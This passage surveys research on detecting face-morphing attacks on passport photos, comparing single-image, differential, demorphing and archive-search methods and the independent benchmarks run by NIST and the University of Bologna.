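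A one-class detector trains only on bona fide photos and flags whatever departs from them. In *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection*, Fang, Boutros and Damer (2022) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a compact code and then rebuilds it. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. However, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) note in *SRL-MAD* that the network can rebuild unfamiliar morphs more accurately than bona fide photos. Their own one-class detector instead condenses a photo's frequency residuals into a single number and compares it with the numbers typical of bona fide photos.

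Self-supervised detectors such as SelfMAD also start with only bona fide photos, but they create altered versions to serve as examples of morphs. The software slightly distorts a copy of a photo and blends it back into the original, which produces ghosting like that in a landmark morph even though the picture shows only one person. It then adds regular frequency patterns to imitate the traces of GANs and diffusion models. A classifier learns to distinguish the altered photos from the unaltered ones.

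This approach depends on choosing the right traces to imitate. Ivanovska and colleagues tested each kind of trace separately and in combination. Blending traces alone gave an average EER of 7.10 percent, and adding frequency patterns lowered it to 5.63 percent, though the addition made detection worse for some morphs. Frequency patterns alone gave 66 percent, which is worse than guessing.

Marić, Ivanovska and Štruc (2026), in *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Morphing Attack Detection*, trained Gemma-3, an open model that handles both text and images, on similar simulated traces. It averaged an EER of 14.81 percent over 17 sets of morphs. Four open models without such training, given only instructions to examine a photo, averaged between 32 and 48 percent. Those models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

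### Familiar and unfamiliar morphs

A detector may perform poorly because the morphing method is new to it or because the photos come from unfamiliar cameras and people. Most studies change both at once. Marić and colleagues' results for three older detectors come closer to isolating the effect of the method, because one of their collections, MorGAN, contains both landmark and GAN morphs. The table gives the EERs on that collection.

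| Detector | Trained on landmark morphs: EER on landmark morphs | Trained on landmark morphs: EER on GAN morphs | Trained on GAN morphs: EER on GAN morphs | Trained on GAN morphs: EER on landmark morphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-MAD | 8.43% | 27.41% | 0.40% | 40.16% |
| PW-MAD | 9.71% | 42.80% | 8.84% | 34.37% |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | 10.61% | 42.57% | 24.90% | 46.42% |

Every detector did much worse on kinds of morph it hadn't trained on. The most extreme case was Inception-MAD, which was almost perfect on the GAN morphs it had trained on but close to guessing on landmark morphs from the same collection. On five sets of morphs from a different photo collection, its equal error rate was between 55 and 86 percent.

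The newer detectors do better in their developers' own tests:

| Detector | Training data | Test data | Average EER | Lowest and highest EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD | 25,000 bona fide photos from SMDD, with simulated traces | 14 sets of morphs | 5.63% | 0% and 18.14% |
| FD-MAD | Bona fide photos and landmark morphs from SMDD | FRLL-Morph, 5 sets | 1.85% | 0% and 9.25% |
| FD-MAD | The same | MAD22, 5 sets | 6.12% | 0% and 18.40% |
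| SRL-MAD | Bona fide photos from SMDD | 9 sets of morphs | 4.76% | 0% and 16.47% |
| R-FLoRA | Real bona fide photos and seven kinds of morph | The same seven kinds, made from FRLL photos | 4.00% or 7.14%, depending on the training collection | Averages only |
| R-FLoRA | The same | The same seven kinds, made from MS40 photos | 15.31% or 20.23%, depending on the training collection | Averages only |

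FD-MAD had an EER of 0 percent on FRLL-Morph and 2.54 percent on MAD22 when the morphs came from the same tool as those in its training data. On other kinds of morph, its EER ranged from 0 to 18.40 percent, so a new kind is not always harder to detect.

A detector's error rate can rise as much on photos from a new source as on morphs made by a new method. R-FLoRA had trained on all seven kinds of morph in its tests, but its EER was still higher on MS40, a collection of studio portraits, than on the FRLL photos. With one training collection, the EER was 20.23 percent on MS40 and 4.00 percent on FRLL. With the other, it was 15.31 percent and 7.14 percent. SRL-MAD had an EER of 0.12 percent on one set of morphs and 16.47 percent on another made with the same software from different people's photos.

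SMDD may be part of the problem. SelfMAD, FD-MAD and SRL-MAD all learned what a bona fide photo looks like from its faces, which were generated by a GAN. The generator's traces therefore appeared in photos labeled bona fide, which could make a detector more likely to miss GAN morphs. SelfMAD's three highest EERs were all on GAN morphs, and these were the only morphs in FRLL-Morph that FD-MAD had trouble detecting. But SRL-MAD had an EER of only 1.92 percent on one set of GAN morphs, so the choice of training faces can't be the whole explanation.

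The very low figures also rest on few bona fide photos. MAD22 has 204, so one wrongly flagged photo moves the BSCER by half a percentage point. Even a detector that flags none of the 204 could have a true error rate of about 1.5 percent. FRLL-Morph and MAD22 also both draw on the Face Research Lab London (FRLL) collection, so success on both is less impressive than it looks.

Comparing results from different papers is riskier still. *FD-MAD* reports an EER of 3.85 percent on one FRLL-Morph set for MADation, another detector built on a large image model, while *SRL-MAD* reports 27.94 percent on the same set. The same three researchers wrote both papers but took their comparison figures from different earlier work. SelfMAD's average of 5.63 percent became 28 to 38 percent in Ramachandra's comparison. If Ramachandra retrained SelfMAD on the same collections as R-FLoRA, it had at most about 2,000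 bona fide photos instead of 25,000, which might explain some of the gap. Independent tests on hidden data avoid some of these problems.

### Does a detector learn what a morph is?

These failures suggest that a detector trained on known attacks learns to recognize the software that made them rather than morphing itself. Unlike a bona fide photo, a labeled morph combines two people and carries traces of a particular program. If the traces alone are enough to sort the training photos correctly, the detector can succeed in training without learning to look for a second person.

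An early result fits this account. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors generally missed more than 88 percent of morphs when set to flag 1 percent of bona fide photos. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5 percent of morphs made with the university's own technique, which the detector's developers knew.

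To keep detection software from relying on blending traces, *MorphGuard* (2025) uses "selfmorphs", which blend two photos of the same person, and labels them bona fide. Because the traces then appear under both labels, the software can't use them to identify a morph and has to rely on whatever distinguishes a blend of two people from a blend of one.

SelfMAD also blends a person's photo with itself, but labels the result an attack. Its training pictures never combine two people, so it cannot have learned to find a second identity. It is instead meant to learn traces general enough to appear in many kinds of morph. This works fairly well, judging by its average EER of 5.63 percent, against 16.70 percent for the best detector trained on labeled morphs in the same comparison. If someone edited an honest portrait by blending two shots of the same person, SelfMAD ought to flag it, while *MorphGuard*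 would treat it as bona fide.

One-class detectors are trained only on bona fide photos, so they can't memorize a morphing program's traces either, but they can fit their training photos too closely. Ivanovska and colleagues point out that such detectors often flag legitimate pictures when the training photos don't cover real-world variety. SRL-MAD's uneven results on different people's photos may be an example.

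IDistill, a detector from 2023, is designed to detect the second person directly by estimating whether a face contains two identities. In Paulo and colleagues' FD-MAD paper, IDistill's EER was between 1.96 and 4.01 percent on all five FRLL-Morph sets. FD-MAD had a lower average EER but did worse on the GAN morphs (9.25 percent against 1.96). This is modest evidence that software can learn something about identity from one photo. But R-FLoRA, which was built on a large general model and trained on seven kinds of morph, still got much of its accuracy from small traces. When Ramachandra removed its fine-detail measurements, its EER on a development set rose from 4.94 to 15.78 percent.

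The criticism is largely right about detectors trained on one or two kinds of labeled morph. It applies less to self-supervised detectors, which learn to recognize a broader range of traces, but a morph that left no measurable trace would still defeat them. A plausible blend of two faces could also be the face of a third person, and without a second photo there may be no way to tell.

### Compressed files and paper photos

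Relying on small traces becomes a problem when a photo loses detail before anyone checks it. Compression discards fine detail that a viewer would hardly miss, including some of the evidence of blending, and adds marks of its own. In Ramachandra's tests, the strongest JPEG compression raised R-FLoRA's EER from 4 to 13 percent, and the heaviest blur and noise raised it to between 27 and 29 percent.

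Marriott (2025), in *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, tested a detector from the company Idemia on more than 22,000 images from three sets of identity-document photos and one of police mugshots. With the detection threshold fixed, light compression did not increase the share of morphs the detector missed, while heavy compression raised or lowered the detection rate, depending on the file format, and caused more false alarms on bona fide photos. Adjusting the threshold to the file size helped little. Retraining the detector on heavily compressed photos helped more, but accuracy stayed far below that on uncompressed photos.

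Marriott concludes that an attacker cannot use compression to evade detection, because compression also triggers more alarms. That seems too strong for heavy compression, since an office that received many false alarms would probably raise its threshold and then miss more morphs. A safer conclusion is that the office should run the detector on the photo as the applicant submitted it, before shrinking it for storage on a chip. Marriott also recommends that QR codes, which have room for only a tiny picture, carry only securely captured photos.

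Printing and scanning do more damage. A printer turns smooth color into a pattern of ink dots, the paper scatters light, and the scanner's sensor adds its own noise. These changes may obscure the camera's noise pattern and the finest blending traces, but the broad shape of the face, which face recognition software mostly uses, survives.

NIST saw the effect in 2020, when Ngan and colleagues ran detectors on printed and scanned photos. Most missed few morphs, but only because they classified nearly every scanned photo as a morph. The Bologna detector, by contrast, missed more morphs in the scanned photos than in the digital versions of the same photos.

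Newer detectors have the same weakness. Paulo, Proença and Neves (*Printed and Scanned*, 2026) printed and scanned all 5,687 images in their version of MAD22, which also includes diffusion morphs. They then tested eight detectors trained only on digital images, and the average EER rose from 11 percent to about 42 percent. The EER of the researchers' own detector, FD-MAD, rose from 5.10 percent to more than 75 percent, so it tended to rate bona fide photos as more suspicious than morphs. FD-MAD measures frequencies, which makes it clearly vulnerable to a printer's regular dots. SelfMAD++, the successor to SelfMAD, held up best, with an EER that rose from 1.06 percent to between 7 and 8.5 percent. Scanning at a higher resolution made almost no difference to the average, and a second scanner gave similar results.

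Paulo and colleagues also ran four face recognition systems at an FMR of 0.1 percent and found that scanning did not make the morphs less effective. Depending on the system and the kind of morph, the MMPMR was 71 to 99 percent for the digital images and 81 to nearly 100 percent for the scanned ones.

A passport office that accepts paper photos therefore can't rely on a detector's results on digital images. It needs to test the detector on scanned photos, both morphed and bona fide, at the threshold it intends to use. On scanned photos, NIST mostly saw false alarms, while Paulo and colleagues report that FD-MAD missed more morphs. Training on scanned photos, or on simulations of them, has improved detectors in earlier work. But the office controls only its own scanner, not the many printers that applicants use, and the 2026 study tried just one printer. If the office accepts both paper and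 digital photos, the applicant can also choose which of the two tests the picture has to pass.

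## Detecting a morph by comparison with a trusted photo

Differential morphing attack detection (D-MAD) compares the suspect photo with a trusted photo of the person presenting it. The applicant must have had no control over the trusted photo, which NIST describes as "known to be genuine." At a border gate, this is the live photo. A passport office might use a photo from an earlier application or take one at the counter.

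A passport photo that blends two people only partly matches the person at the camera. A detector can measure this identity mismatch, which *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) describes as evidence that single-image inspection lacks. Because the detector need not rely on ghostly outlines or camera noise, its performance should depend less on which program made the morph or whether someone printed and scanned it.

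The gate already makes one such comparison when it matches the traveler to the passport photo, but a threshold strict enough to exclude morphs would also reject many honest travelers. A useful detector has to distinguish a score lowered because a second person's face was blended into the photo from one lowered by aging or poor light.

### Classifying the difference between two embeddings

A similarity score reduces two embeddings, each a long list of numbers, to a single number, which loses information. The method in *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* keeps more of it by subtracting one embedding from the other and passing the whole list of differences to a classifier trained on bona fide pairs and on pairs that include a morph. Two pairs with the same similarity score can have different patterns of differences, and the classifier may learn which patterns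 tend to come from a second person.

Like most differential detectors, this one needs labeled morphs for training, and its accuracy varies across test sets. In figures that Jin and colleagues collected from earlier papers, its equal error rate (EER) was 0.1 percent on AMSL, a set of landmark morphs, and 12.8 percent on the first version of FEI Morph, another collection.

### Demorphing: subtracting the person at the camera

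Demorphing tries to undo the blend by removing the live person's contribution from the passport photo. The software then checks whether the remaining face is still the same person. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shukla and Ross, 2026) credits Ferrara and colleagues with the first successful demonstration.

A trusted photo of one contributor makes it far easier to recover the other contributor's face. If two numbers average 6, they could be 5 and 7 or 1 and 11, but once we know that one of them is 2, the other must be 10. Without a trusted photo, many pairs of faces could have produced the same morph, and one early program tended to return two near copies of the morph. Shukla and Ross report recovering contributors' faces from landmark morphs with over 96 percent accuracy using the morph alone, but separating the faces in a known morph is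 a different task from deciding whether a photo is a morph.

Simple vectors show how the subtraction works. Place the criminal's live photo at (1, 0) and the accomplice's face at (0.2, 0.98), which gives them a similarity of 0.2. An equal blend lies at the average, (0.6, 0.49). To recover the other face, subtract the live person's assumed share, k, and rescale what is left:

remaining face = (passport photo − k × live photo) / (1 − k)

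With k = 0.5, the result is (0.1, 0.49) / 0.5 = (0.2, 0.98), which matches the accomplice exactly. The table also includes two invented examples of bona fide photos of the person at the camera, one recent and one old.

| Passport photo | Before subtraction | After subtraction | Similarity to live photo before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | (0.60, 0.49) | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.77 | 0.20 |
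| Recent bona fide photo | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.92, 0.56) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Old bona fide photo | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.20, 1.60) | 0.60 | 0.12 |

As intended, the morph's score drops sharply and the recent photo's barely changes. But the old photo's score also drops sharply, because subtraction magnifies any difference between the two pictures, whatever its cause. To do better than an ordinary comparison, demorphing software must use some knowledge of faces that subtraction leaves out.

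The share of the morph that came from the person at the camera is also unknown, so *Face Morphing Attack Detection Using Similarity Score Patterns Between De-Morphed and Live Images* (Hoang, Islam and Ahn, 2025) tries five values of k. The method applies the formula to the internal codes of StyleGAN, an image generator, then produces a face from each result and compares it with the live photo. As k rose from 0.1 to 0.5, similarity scores fell by about 0.1 for bona fide photos and by 0.2 to 0.35 for morphs. A small neural network was trained to recognize the two patterns.

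The researchers built their morphs from photos of 1,239 people and tested the detector both on collections and morphing methods used in its training and on new ones. For equal blends, the EER ranged from about 1 to 4 percent. But when set to miss only 0.1 percent of morphs, the detector flagged 11.41 percent of bona fide photos, more than twice the 5 percent limit that Hoang and colleagues take from Frontex. The researchers did not print and scan any photos. They expect similar results for printed and scanned photos, but experience with single-image detectors gives some reason to doubt this.

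### SFDemorpher

*SFDemorpher* (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a trained network. The network uses the passport photo and the live photo to generate a new face, which ordinary face recognition software then compares with the live photo. A low similarity score indicates a morph.

Many earlier demorphing programs were trained only on morphs, so they tended to damage genuine portraits by removing a second person who wasn't there. SFDemorpher's training alternates between genuine photos, for which it should return the same face, and morphs paired with a live photo of the criminal, for which it should return the accomplice's face. About 80 percent of the training data came from a collection of 14,889 computer-generated identities, and the rest came from a collection of 1,653 real people.

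The tests used three datasets of real people who did not appear in the training data: FRLL-Morphs-UTW (102 people), HNU-FM (63) and FEI Morph V2 (200). The datasets covered 13 morphing methods, one of which was used to train SFDemorpher. With the criminal at the camera, SFDemorpher's equal error rate was 0.08 percent on FRLL-Morphs-UTW, 0.27 percent on HNU-FM and 0.25 percent on FEI Morph V2.

Those are excellent figures, but AdaFace, an ordinary face recognition model with no demorphing, had EERs of 0.08, 0.74 and 0.20 percent. The difference on FEI Morph V2 is meaningless, since one wrong flag among its 400 bona fide pairs amounts to 0.25 percent. A plain comparison with a well-chosen threshold was already almost perfect on two of the three collections, probably because the bona fide pairs were so easy to match. The two photos of each person differed in expression, lighting or what the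 person was wearing, but they were not taken nine years apart.

### Re-morphing: adding the person at the camera

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed the opposite operation. Their method blends the passport photo with the live photo and measures how much closer the result is to the live photo than the passport photo was. If s is the similarity between the passport photo and the live photo, and s′ the similarity between the new blend and the live photo, the detection score is

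Δs = s′ − s

For an honest traveler, the passport photo and the live photo show the same person, so blending them should change little. If the passport photo is a morph, blending in the live photo adds more of the person at the camera and dilutes the other contributor, so similarity should rise. The method needs no training on labeled morphs.

In the idealized geometry of embeddings, a further equal blend lands halfway between the two photos, so s′ = √((1 + s)/2). The recent photo's score in the table would then rise from 0.96 to 0.99 (a gain of 0.03), and the morph's from 0.77 to 0.94 (0.17). The old bona fide photo's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.89 (0.29), making it look more suspicious than the morph. This conflicts with Jin and colleagues' expectation that moderate differences between two photos of one person will matter little, because recognition software should still identify the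 blend as that person. In this geometry, Δs depends only on s, so it adds no information to the original comparison. Any improvement has to come from the way real blending software departs from simple averaging.

The experimental results are consistent with that interpretation. On FEI Morph V2, re-morphing with a landmark or diffusion tool detected morphs modestly better than plain similarity did, while re-morphing with a GAN made detection worse. The researchers suspect that the GAN changed people's identities while reconstructing their faces. On AMSL, the landmark version made no errors, which they interpret as near-perfect performance on one benchmark, not proof that the method always works. They tested only digital images.

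### When the accomplice is at the camera

Both contributors can present the passport, and they are not equally easy to catch. The table shows EERs on FEI Morph V2.

| Method | Criminal at the camera | Accomplice at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison with AdaFace (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers) | 0.20% | 11.88% |
| SFDemorpher | 0.25% | 5.33% |
| Plain comparison, average of four models (Jin and colleagues) | 1.7% | 15% |
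| Re-morphing with a landmark tool | 1.2% | 12% |
| Re-morphing with a diffusion tool | 1.1% | 11% |
| Re-morphing with a GAN | 4.5% | 24% |

The two papers used different recognition models, and Ismayilov and Spreeuwers left out one of the collection's seven morphing methods, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between the columns appears in every row. (The SFDemorpher paper labels each case by the face the software tries to recover, so "criminal restoration" refers to the accomplice at the camera.)

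This is because the morph has to look like the accomplice to get through the application. Many morphs blend only the inner face and keep the accomplice's own hair, ears and outline. Some in FEI Morph also contain a larger share of the accomplice's face. In the SFDemorpher tests, honest pairs had an average similarity of about 0.88 under AdaFace. Morphs averaged about 0.40 against the criminal's live photo but 0.70 against the accomplice's, a much smaller gap from the honest pairs.

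Demorphing lowered the accomplice's average from 0.70 to about 0.43 and cut the EER by more than half. This is the clearest evidence that demorphing improves on an ordinary comparison. At a setting that missed only 1 percent of these morphs, it still flagged 21 percent of bona fide photos, compared with 45.25 percent for AdaFace alone. The landmark version of re-morphing flagged 56 percent on average at that setting.

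The result also depends on the recognition software that makes the final comparison. With ArcFace, an older model, SFDemorpher's EER with the accomplice at the camera rose to 12.3 percent. A detector can also combine identity with traces of editing, which may remain even in a morph that closely resembles the accomplice. ACIdA, which does this, had an EER of 10.50 percent in the same comparison, slightly better than AdaFace alone but much worse than SFDemorpher.

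### Using video from the gate

Gate cameras often record a stream of frames, but most differential detectors use only one. Borghi, Franco and colleagues introduced video-based detection in *V-MAD* (2024) to use the rest. A detector can combine its results from several frames, giving less weight to blurred or badly posed ones or dropping them.

Extra frames reduce errors caused by momentary changes, such as a blink or a turned head. They cannot correct errors that all the frames share, such as those caused by nine years of aging. More frames can also help the attacker if the gate opens as soon as any one of them matches.

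A competition at the 2026 International Joint Conference on Biometrics tested the idea on withheld videos of real and computer-generated people. The synthetic collection, the University of Bologna's *VAMONOT-S* (2026), pairs passport-style photos with AI-generated videos of 55 invented identities. In some videos, the person walks toward a fixed camera, as they would at an airport checkpoint. In others, they wear a hat and glasses or move their head freely. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that the competition drew 24 valid submissions. Nicolò Di Domenico, one of the organizers, called the results promising but wanted more large datasets. With 55 synthetic identities, even a perfect score would provide little evidence about whether a detector wrongly flags one honest traveler in 100.

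### Searching the archive

A passport office has an archive of past applicants, which a border gate usually lacks. Many offices already search it for people who apply twice under different names. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, tested whether the same search could reveal morphs.

The search compares a new photo with everyone on file and returns a ranked list of the most similar people. The useful evidence is in the two highest scores, as these invented examples show for an archive with one photo per person:

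| Application | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal with a bona fide photo | 0.90, the applicant | 0.30, a stranger |
| Renewal with a morph, both contributors on file | 0.77, one contributor | 0.75, the other contributor |
| Renewal with a morph, only the applicant on file | 0.77, the applicant | 0.30, a stranger |
| First application with a bona fide photo | 0.30, a stranger | 0.28, another stranger |
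| First application with a morph, neither contributor on file | 0.30, a stranger | 0.28, another stranger |

At renewal, a genuine photo should match the applicant strongly and nobody else. A morph should match two people fairly well, or only the applicant but less strongly than usual. If the archive holds several photos of each person, an honest applicant can also get two high scores, both from their own earlier photos. At a first application, an honest applicant's photo and a morph both produce two low scores. If only the criminal is on file, a morph might match that person with a middling score, but so could an honest lookalike's photo.

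NIST tested this on galleries of 1.6 million people with eight search algorithms. The researchers made 40,799 morphs by pairing contributors of the same sex and place of birth whose ages were within a year. They kept the 21,393 morphs that matched both contributors on every recognition program tested. They then trained a small neural network to separate morphs from bona fide photos using the two highest scores. The table gives the best detection rates at renewal.

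| Photos on file | Morphs caught with 1 false alarm per 1,000 bona fide photos | Morphs caught with 1 per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One of each contributor | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant, none of the other contributor | 65% | 77% |

In the best result at a first application, the software caught 0.2 percent of morphs and falsely flagged one in 1,000 bona fide photos. Flagging one in 1,000 photos at random would catch 0.1 percent of morphs, so the method is practically useless there.

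This method looks promising for passport renewals. An office would have about 10 false alarms to investigate among 10,000 honest applications, and it would catch roughly five morphs in six if it had several earlier photos on file. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, in *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, point out that an office can use its existing search system and send only flagged cases to a person. They also see a possible use at border gates with access to a central database.

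The test conditions were favorable, though, because staff had taken the photos in immigration offices with dedicated cameras and lighting. Photos that applicants supply vary more and would probably produce a wider spread of scores for honest applicants. The figures also hold only if the earlier photos are not morphs. If someone got a morph into the archive at a first application, a similar picture at renewal would match it strongly and look like an ordinary renewal. An archive of photos supplied by applicants is therefore less trustworthy than a live photo, even though the state has stored it for years.

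### Age, picture quality and family resemblance

The most worrying gap in the evidence concerns aging. The worked example shows how both demorphing and re-morphing could mistake an old, unmorphed photo for a morph. Software may learn to tell the effects of age from those of a second face, but the SFDemorpher and re-morphing results don't establish that it has. Until someone tests these methods on pairs of photos taken many years apart, their error rates are best read as rates for fairly new passports.

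With the accomplice at the camera, Ismayilov and Spreeuwers also changed the brightness of both photos, added noise, compressed them and lowered their resolution, and SFDemorpher performed about as well as before. Simulated printing and scanning raised its EER from 5.33 to 6.73 percent. This was much smaller than the increase for most single-image detectors on scanned photos, as one would expect of a method based on identity, although simulated prints and scans are easier to handle than real ones from many unknown sources.

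Demorphing can miss a morph of two close relatives, because the recovered face may still match the person at the camera. Suppose two sisters' embeddings have a similarity of 0.6. An ideal morph of them would score 0.89 against each, about as high as an honest photo might. Perfect demorphing would recover the absent sister's face, but it would still score 0.6 against the sister at the camera, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.4. A sister that similar could get through the gate on the other's ordinary passport anyway, so the morph would gain her little. Relatives who fall just short of matching are the harder cases. An archive search might also flag an honest applicant whose sister is on file, because both sisters would score well against the submitted photo.

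Published tests include people who look alike, but that isn't quite the same thing. Hoang and colleagues paired each person with the four most similar faces of the same sex, and NIST matched people by demographics. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, 2024) addresses similar faces directly. In Jin and colleagues' comparison on the first version of FEI Morph, that paper's detector had an EER of 2.3 percent with the criminal at the camera and 10.2 percent with the accomplice, so resemblance to the person presenting the passport still raised the error rate.

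### Detection before and after issue

Differential detection is most accurate when the criminal stands at a border gate, but by then the state has already issued the passport, and the criminal may have used it many times at borders with no morph detector. The morph is hardest to detect during the application, because the person at the counter is the accomplice. An archive search can help at that point, but only if the applicant has been photographed before. An office that takes a trusted photo at the counter for comparison could put that photo in the passport instead of checking the one the applicant brought.

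A false alarm at the border delays an honest traveler. According to Biometric Update, Mei Ngan of NIST suggested at the May 2026 workshop that agencies could run detectors "behind the scenes" and investigate flagged cases afterward. This would show an agency how its detector performs on real travelers without slowing the line. It could also help investigators find a morphed passport so the state can cancel it, though the person who used it may already have crossed.

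## Independent benchmarks on hidden data

SelfMAD, FD-MAD and SFDemorpher report tests that the developers ran on photos they chose themselves. Most published error rates for morph detectors come from tests of this kind. An agency deciding whether to buy a detector needs to know how well it works on photos its developer has never seen, and detectors usually do worse on those photos than the developers' figures suggest.

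### Why developers' own tests look too good

*Morphing Attack Detection – Database, Evaluation Platform and Benchmarking* (Raja, Busch and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems. First, detectors overfit to the peculiarities of their developers' photo collection, and the test photos often come from the same collection. Second, even researchers who keep test photos out of training eventually fit the detector to them if they repeatedly look at which photos it got wrong, change it and test again.

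Luck can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each of which would miss 10 percent of morphs in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 morphs. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them misses five morphs or fewer. A team that publishes its best version would then report half the true error rate or less, in good faith. Real versions of one detector share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the reported error rate still tends to be too low.

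In a sequestered test, developers submit finished software to an independent tester, who runs it on hidden photos and sends back error rates but no photos. This prevents developers from choosing easy photos or studying individual failures. They can still submit repeated versions and keep the changes that raise the score, so a hidden test also needs a limit on resubmission or a rule that every result is published.

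### How NIST runs its test

NIST opened FATE MORPH in June 2018, free of charge, to developers anywhere in the world. They send compiled software, which NIST runs offline on its own computers. For each photo, or pair of photos in the differential test, the software returns a decision and a score from 0 to 1. The 2020 report by Ngan and colleagues sorts the morphs into three tiers:

| Tier | Kind of morph | Morphs per set in July 2020 |
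|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-effort morphs with flaws a viewer can see | 1,183 |
| 2 | Morphs from automated methods based on academic research | 171 to 19,978 |
| 3 | High-quality morphs with few visible flaws, mostly made or retouched by hand | 323, 108 and 61 |

There are far more bona fide photos, with 1,047,389 mugshots and 871,984 visa photos. NIST needs that many to measure low false alarm rates. At a rate of one in 1,000, the mugshots yield about 1,000 false alarms, which is enough for a precise estimate, while a collection of 300 photos would probably yield none.

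The benchmark has few high-quality morphs, so its miss rates for them are imprecise. With 323 morphs, a measured miss rate of 36 percent has a margin of error of about five percentage points. In the set of 61 printed and scanned morphs, missing one more morph raises the miss rate by 1.6 points. Busch (2025), in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, still warned about the low number of printed and scanned images in NIST's results.

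### The Bologna platform

The other main public test is the Bologna Online Evaluation Platform (BOEP), which grew out of the European research project SOTAMD. Developers upload their software, and BOEP runs it on a separate server behind a firewall that blocks all connections, so the software cannot send photos out. The platform also shuffles the order of the images, according to Pellegrini's *Evaluating Morphing Attack Detectors* (2024). Under the rules in the University of Bologna's *Differential Morph Attack Detection*, developers must wait 15 or 30 days between submissions to the same benchmark.

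BOEP's SOTAMD photos are of 150 people, photographed at three sites in Norway, Germany and the Netherlands. They include 3,703 printed and scanned morphs, which makes BOEP a much stronger test than NIST's for paper photos. Newer datasets from a second European project, iMARS, use up to 16 morphing methods. But the University of Bologna's *Single-image Morph Attack Detection* lists only 205 or 300 bona fide photos in the iMARS single-image benchmarks. That is too few to measure a low false alarm rate.

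Some of the iMARS benchmarks include only the most dangerous morphs. In the larger single-image collection, 6,522 of 25,200 morphs (26 percent) matched all ten live photos of both contributors on three commercial face recognition systems. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an equally strict condition to other morphs and four publicly available algorithms, the share rounded to zero. The difference supports the suspicion that their figures understated the danger at real gates.

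NIST fixes the share of bona fide photos a detector may flag and reports the share of morphs it misses. BOEP reports the equal error rate (EER), and also fixes the share of missed morphs at 10, 5 or 1 percent and reports the share of bona fide photos the detector flags. NIST's approach is more practical for a border agency, because the agency knows how many alarms its staff can handle but not how many morphs to expect.

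They also differ in how they treat photos that the software can't process. BOEP counts each one as a morph alert, so a failure on an honest traveler's photo counts against the detector. NIST excludes them from the error rates and lists them separately. This difference can matter a good deal, since one detector in the 2020 report failed to process 17 percent of the mugshots.

Universities supplied most of the early entries to NIST. By November 2022 the participants were five universities (Darmstadt, Bologna, West Virginia, Coimbra and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology) and the German security firm secunet. The German research institute Fraunhofer HHI and the company Vision-Box have since joined. According to the University of Bologna's *Statistics*, 362 academic groups, 316 companies and 1,314 independent developers are registered on BOEP's parent platform, which also tests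 fingerprint and palm recognition.

The same page shows that BOEP has evaluated 476 differential and 359 single-image detectors, but developers have published results for only 52 and 31 of them, respectively. Some of the others were probably trial runs. Still, developers who can choose which results to publish will tend to publish the lucky ones, like the team with 20 versions. NIST's 2020 report, by contrast, covered every detector submitted up to that point.

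### What the Bologna exception revealed

In NIST's 2020 test, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the University of Bologna's detector missed 5 percent of morphs made with the university's own technique, compared with more than 88 percent for single-image detection in general. At the same false alarm rate, it missed essentially all the morphs in two other sets, one of low-effort morphs and one made with a different automated method.

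The detector's developers had not seen the sequestered photos behind the Bologna morphs, but they knew the morphing technique. To be a fair guide to performance on unfamiliar morphs, the test also needed a morphing method that was new to the detector. In their 2025 guide for agencies, Ngan and Grother report that FATE MORPH includes both publicly available and sequestered morphing methods. Differential detectors perform more consistently across the two than single-image detectors.

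There was already a hint of this in NIST's 2020 results. All the differential detectors had very high miss rates at a 1 percent false alarm rate, but at 10 percent, one from Darmstadt missed at most 16 percent of morphs in each of six sets. No single-image detector did nearly as well. An agency could hardly use a detector that flags one honest person in ten, but comparing identities was clearly the more promising approach.

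### From 2022 to 2026

The 2022 presentation by Ngan and colleagues reports the best results over time on the 323 handmade morphs, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. In September 2019, all four detectors missed every morph. In September 2021, the best of 19 entries still missed 98.5 percent. By November 2022, a differential detector from secunet missed only 35.7 percent, while the next best entry missed 95.4 percent.

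The progress at that point came from a single entry, whose basic approach wasn't new. The presentation cites *Deep Face Representations*, the 2020 paper that trained a classifier on differences between embeddings. Yet Darmstadt's own detectors based on that paper missed every handmade morph at the same setting. Better training data or a better recognition model may explain the difference in results.

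Across all the morph sets shown, secunet's detector missed between 9 and 36 percent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. When NIST allowed only 0.1 percent, it missed every morph, so it must have scored about one bona fide pair in 1,000 as more suspicious than any morph. Some of these pairs may have been filing errors, since two mugshots of different people under one name would rightly set off a differential detector. Whatever the cause, the detector was useless to an agency that could tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000.

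NIST now ranks detectors by their MACER at a BSCER of 0.003, or three false alarms per 1,000 bona fide photos. That is stricter than the old rate of 1 percent but looser than the setting at which secunet's 2022 detector failed completely. The latest addition to the leaderboard was the fourth version of secunet's detector, in January 2026. NIST has also added a demorphing track, which tests how well software recovers the original faces from a morph.

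At the May 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST gave the example of one of the leading differential detectors, which would catch roughly 72 percent of morphs with one false alarm per 100 bona fide photos, Biometric Update reported. NIST had recently added morphs from two diffusion-based methods to its test data.

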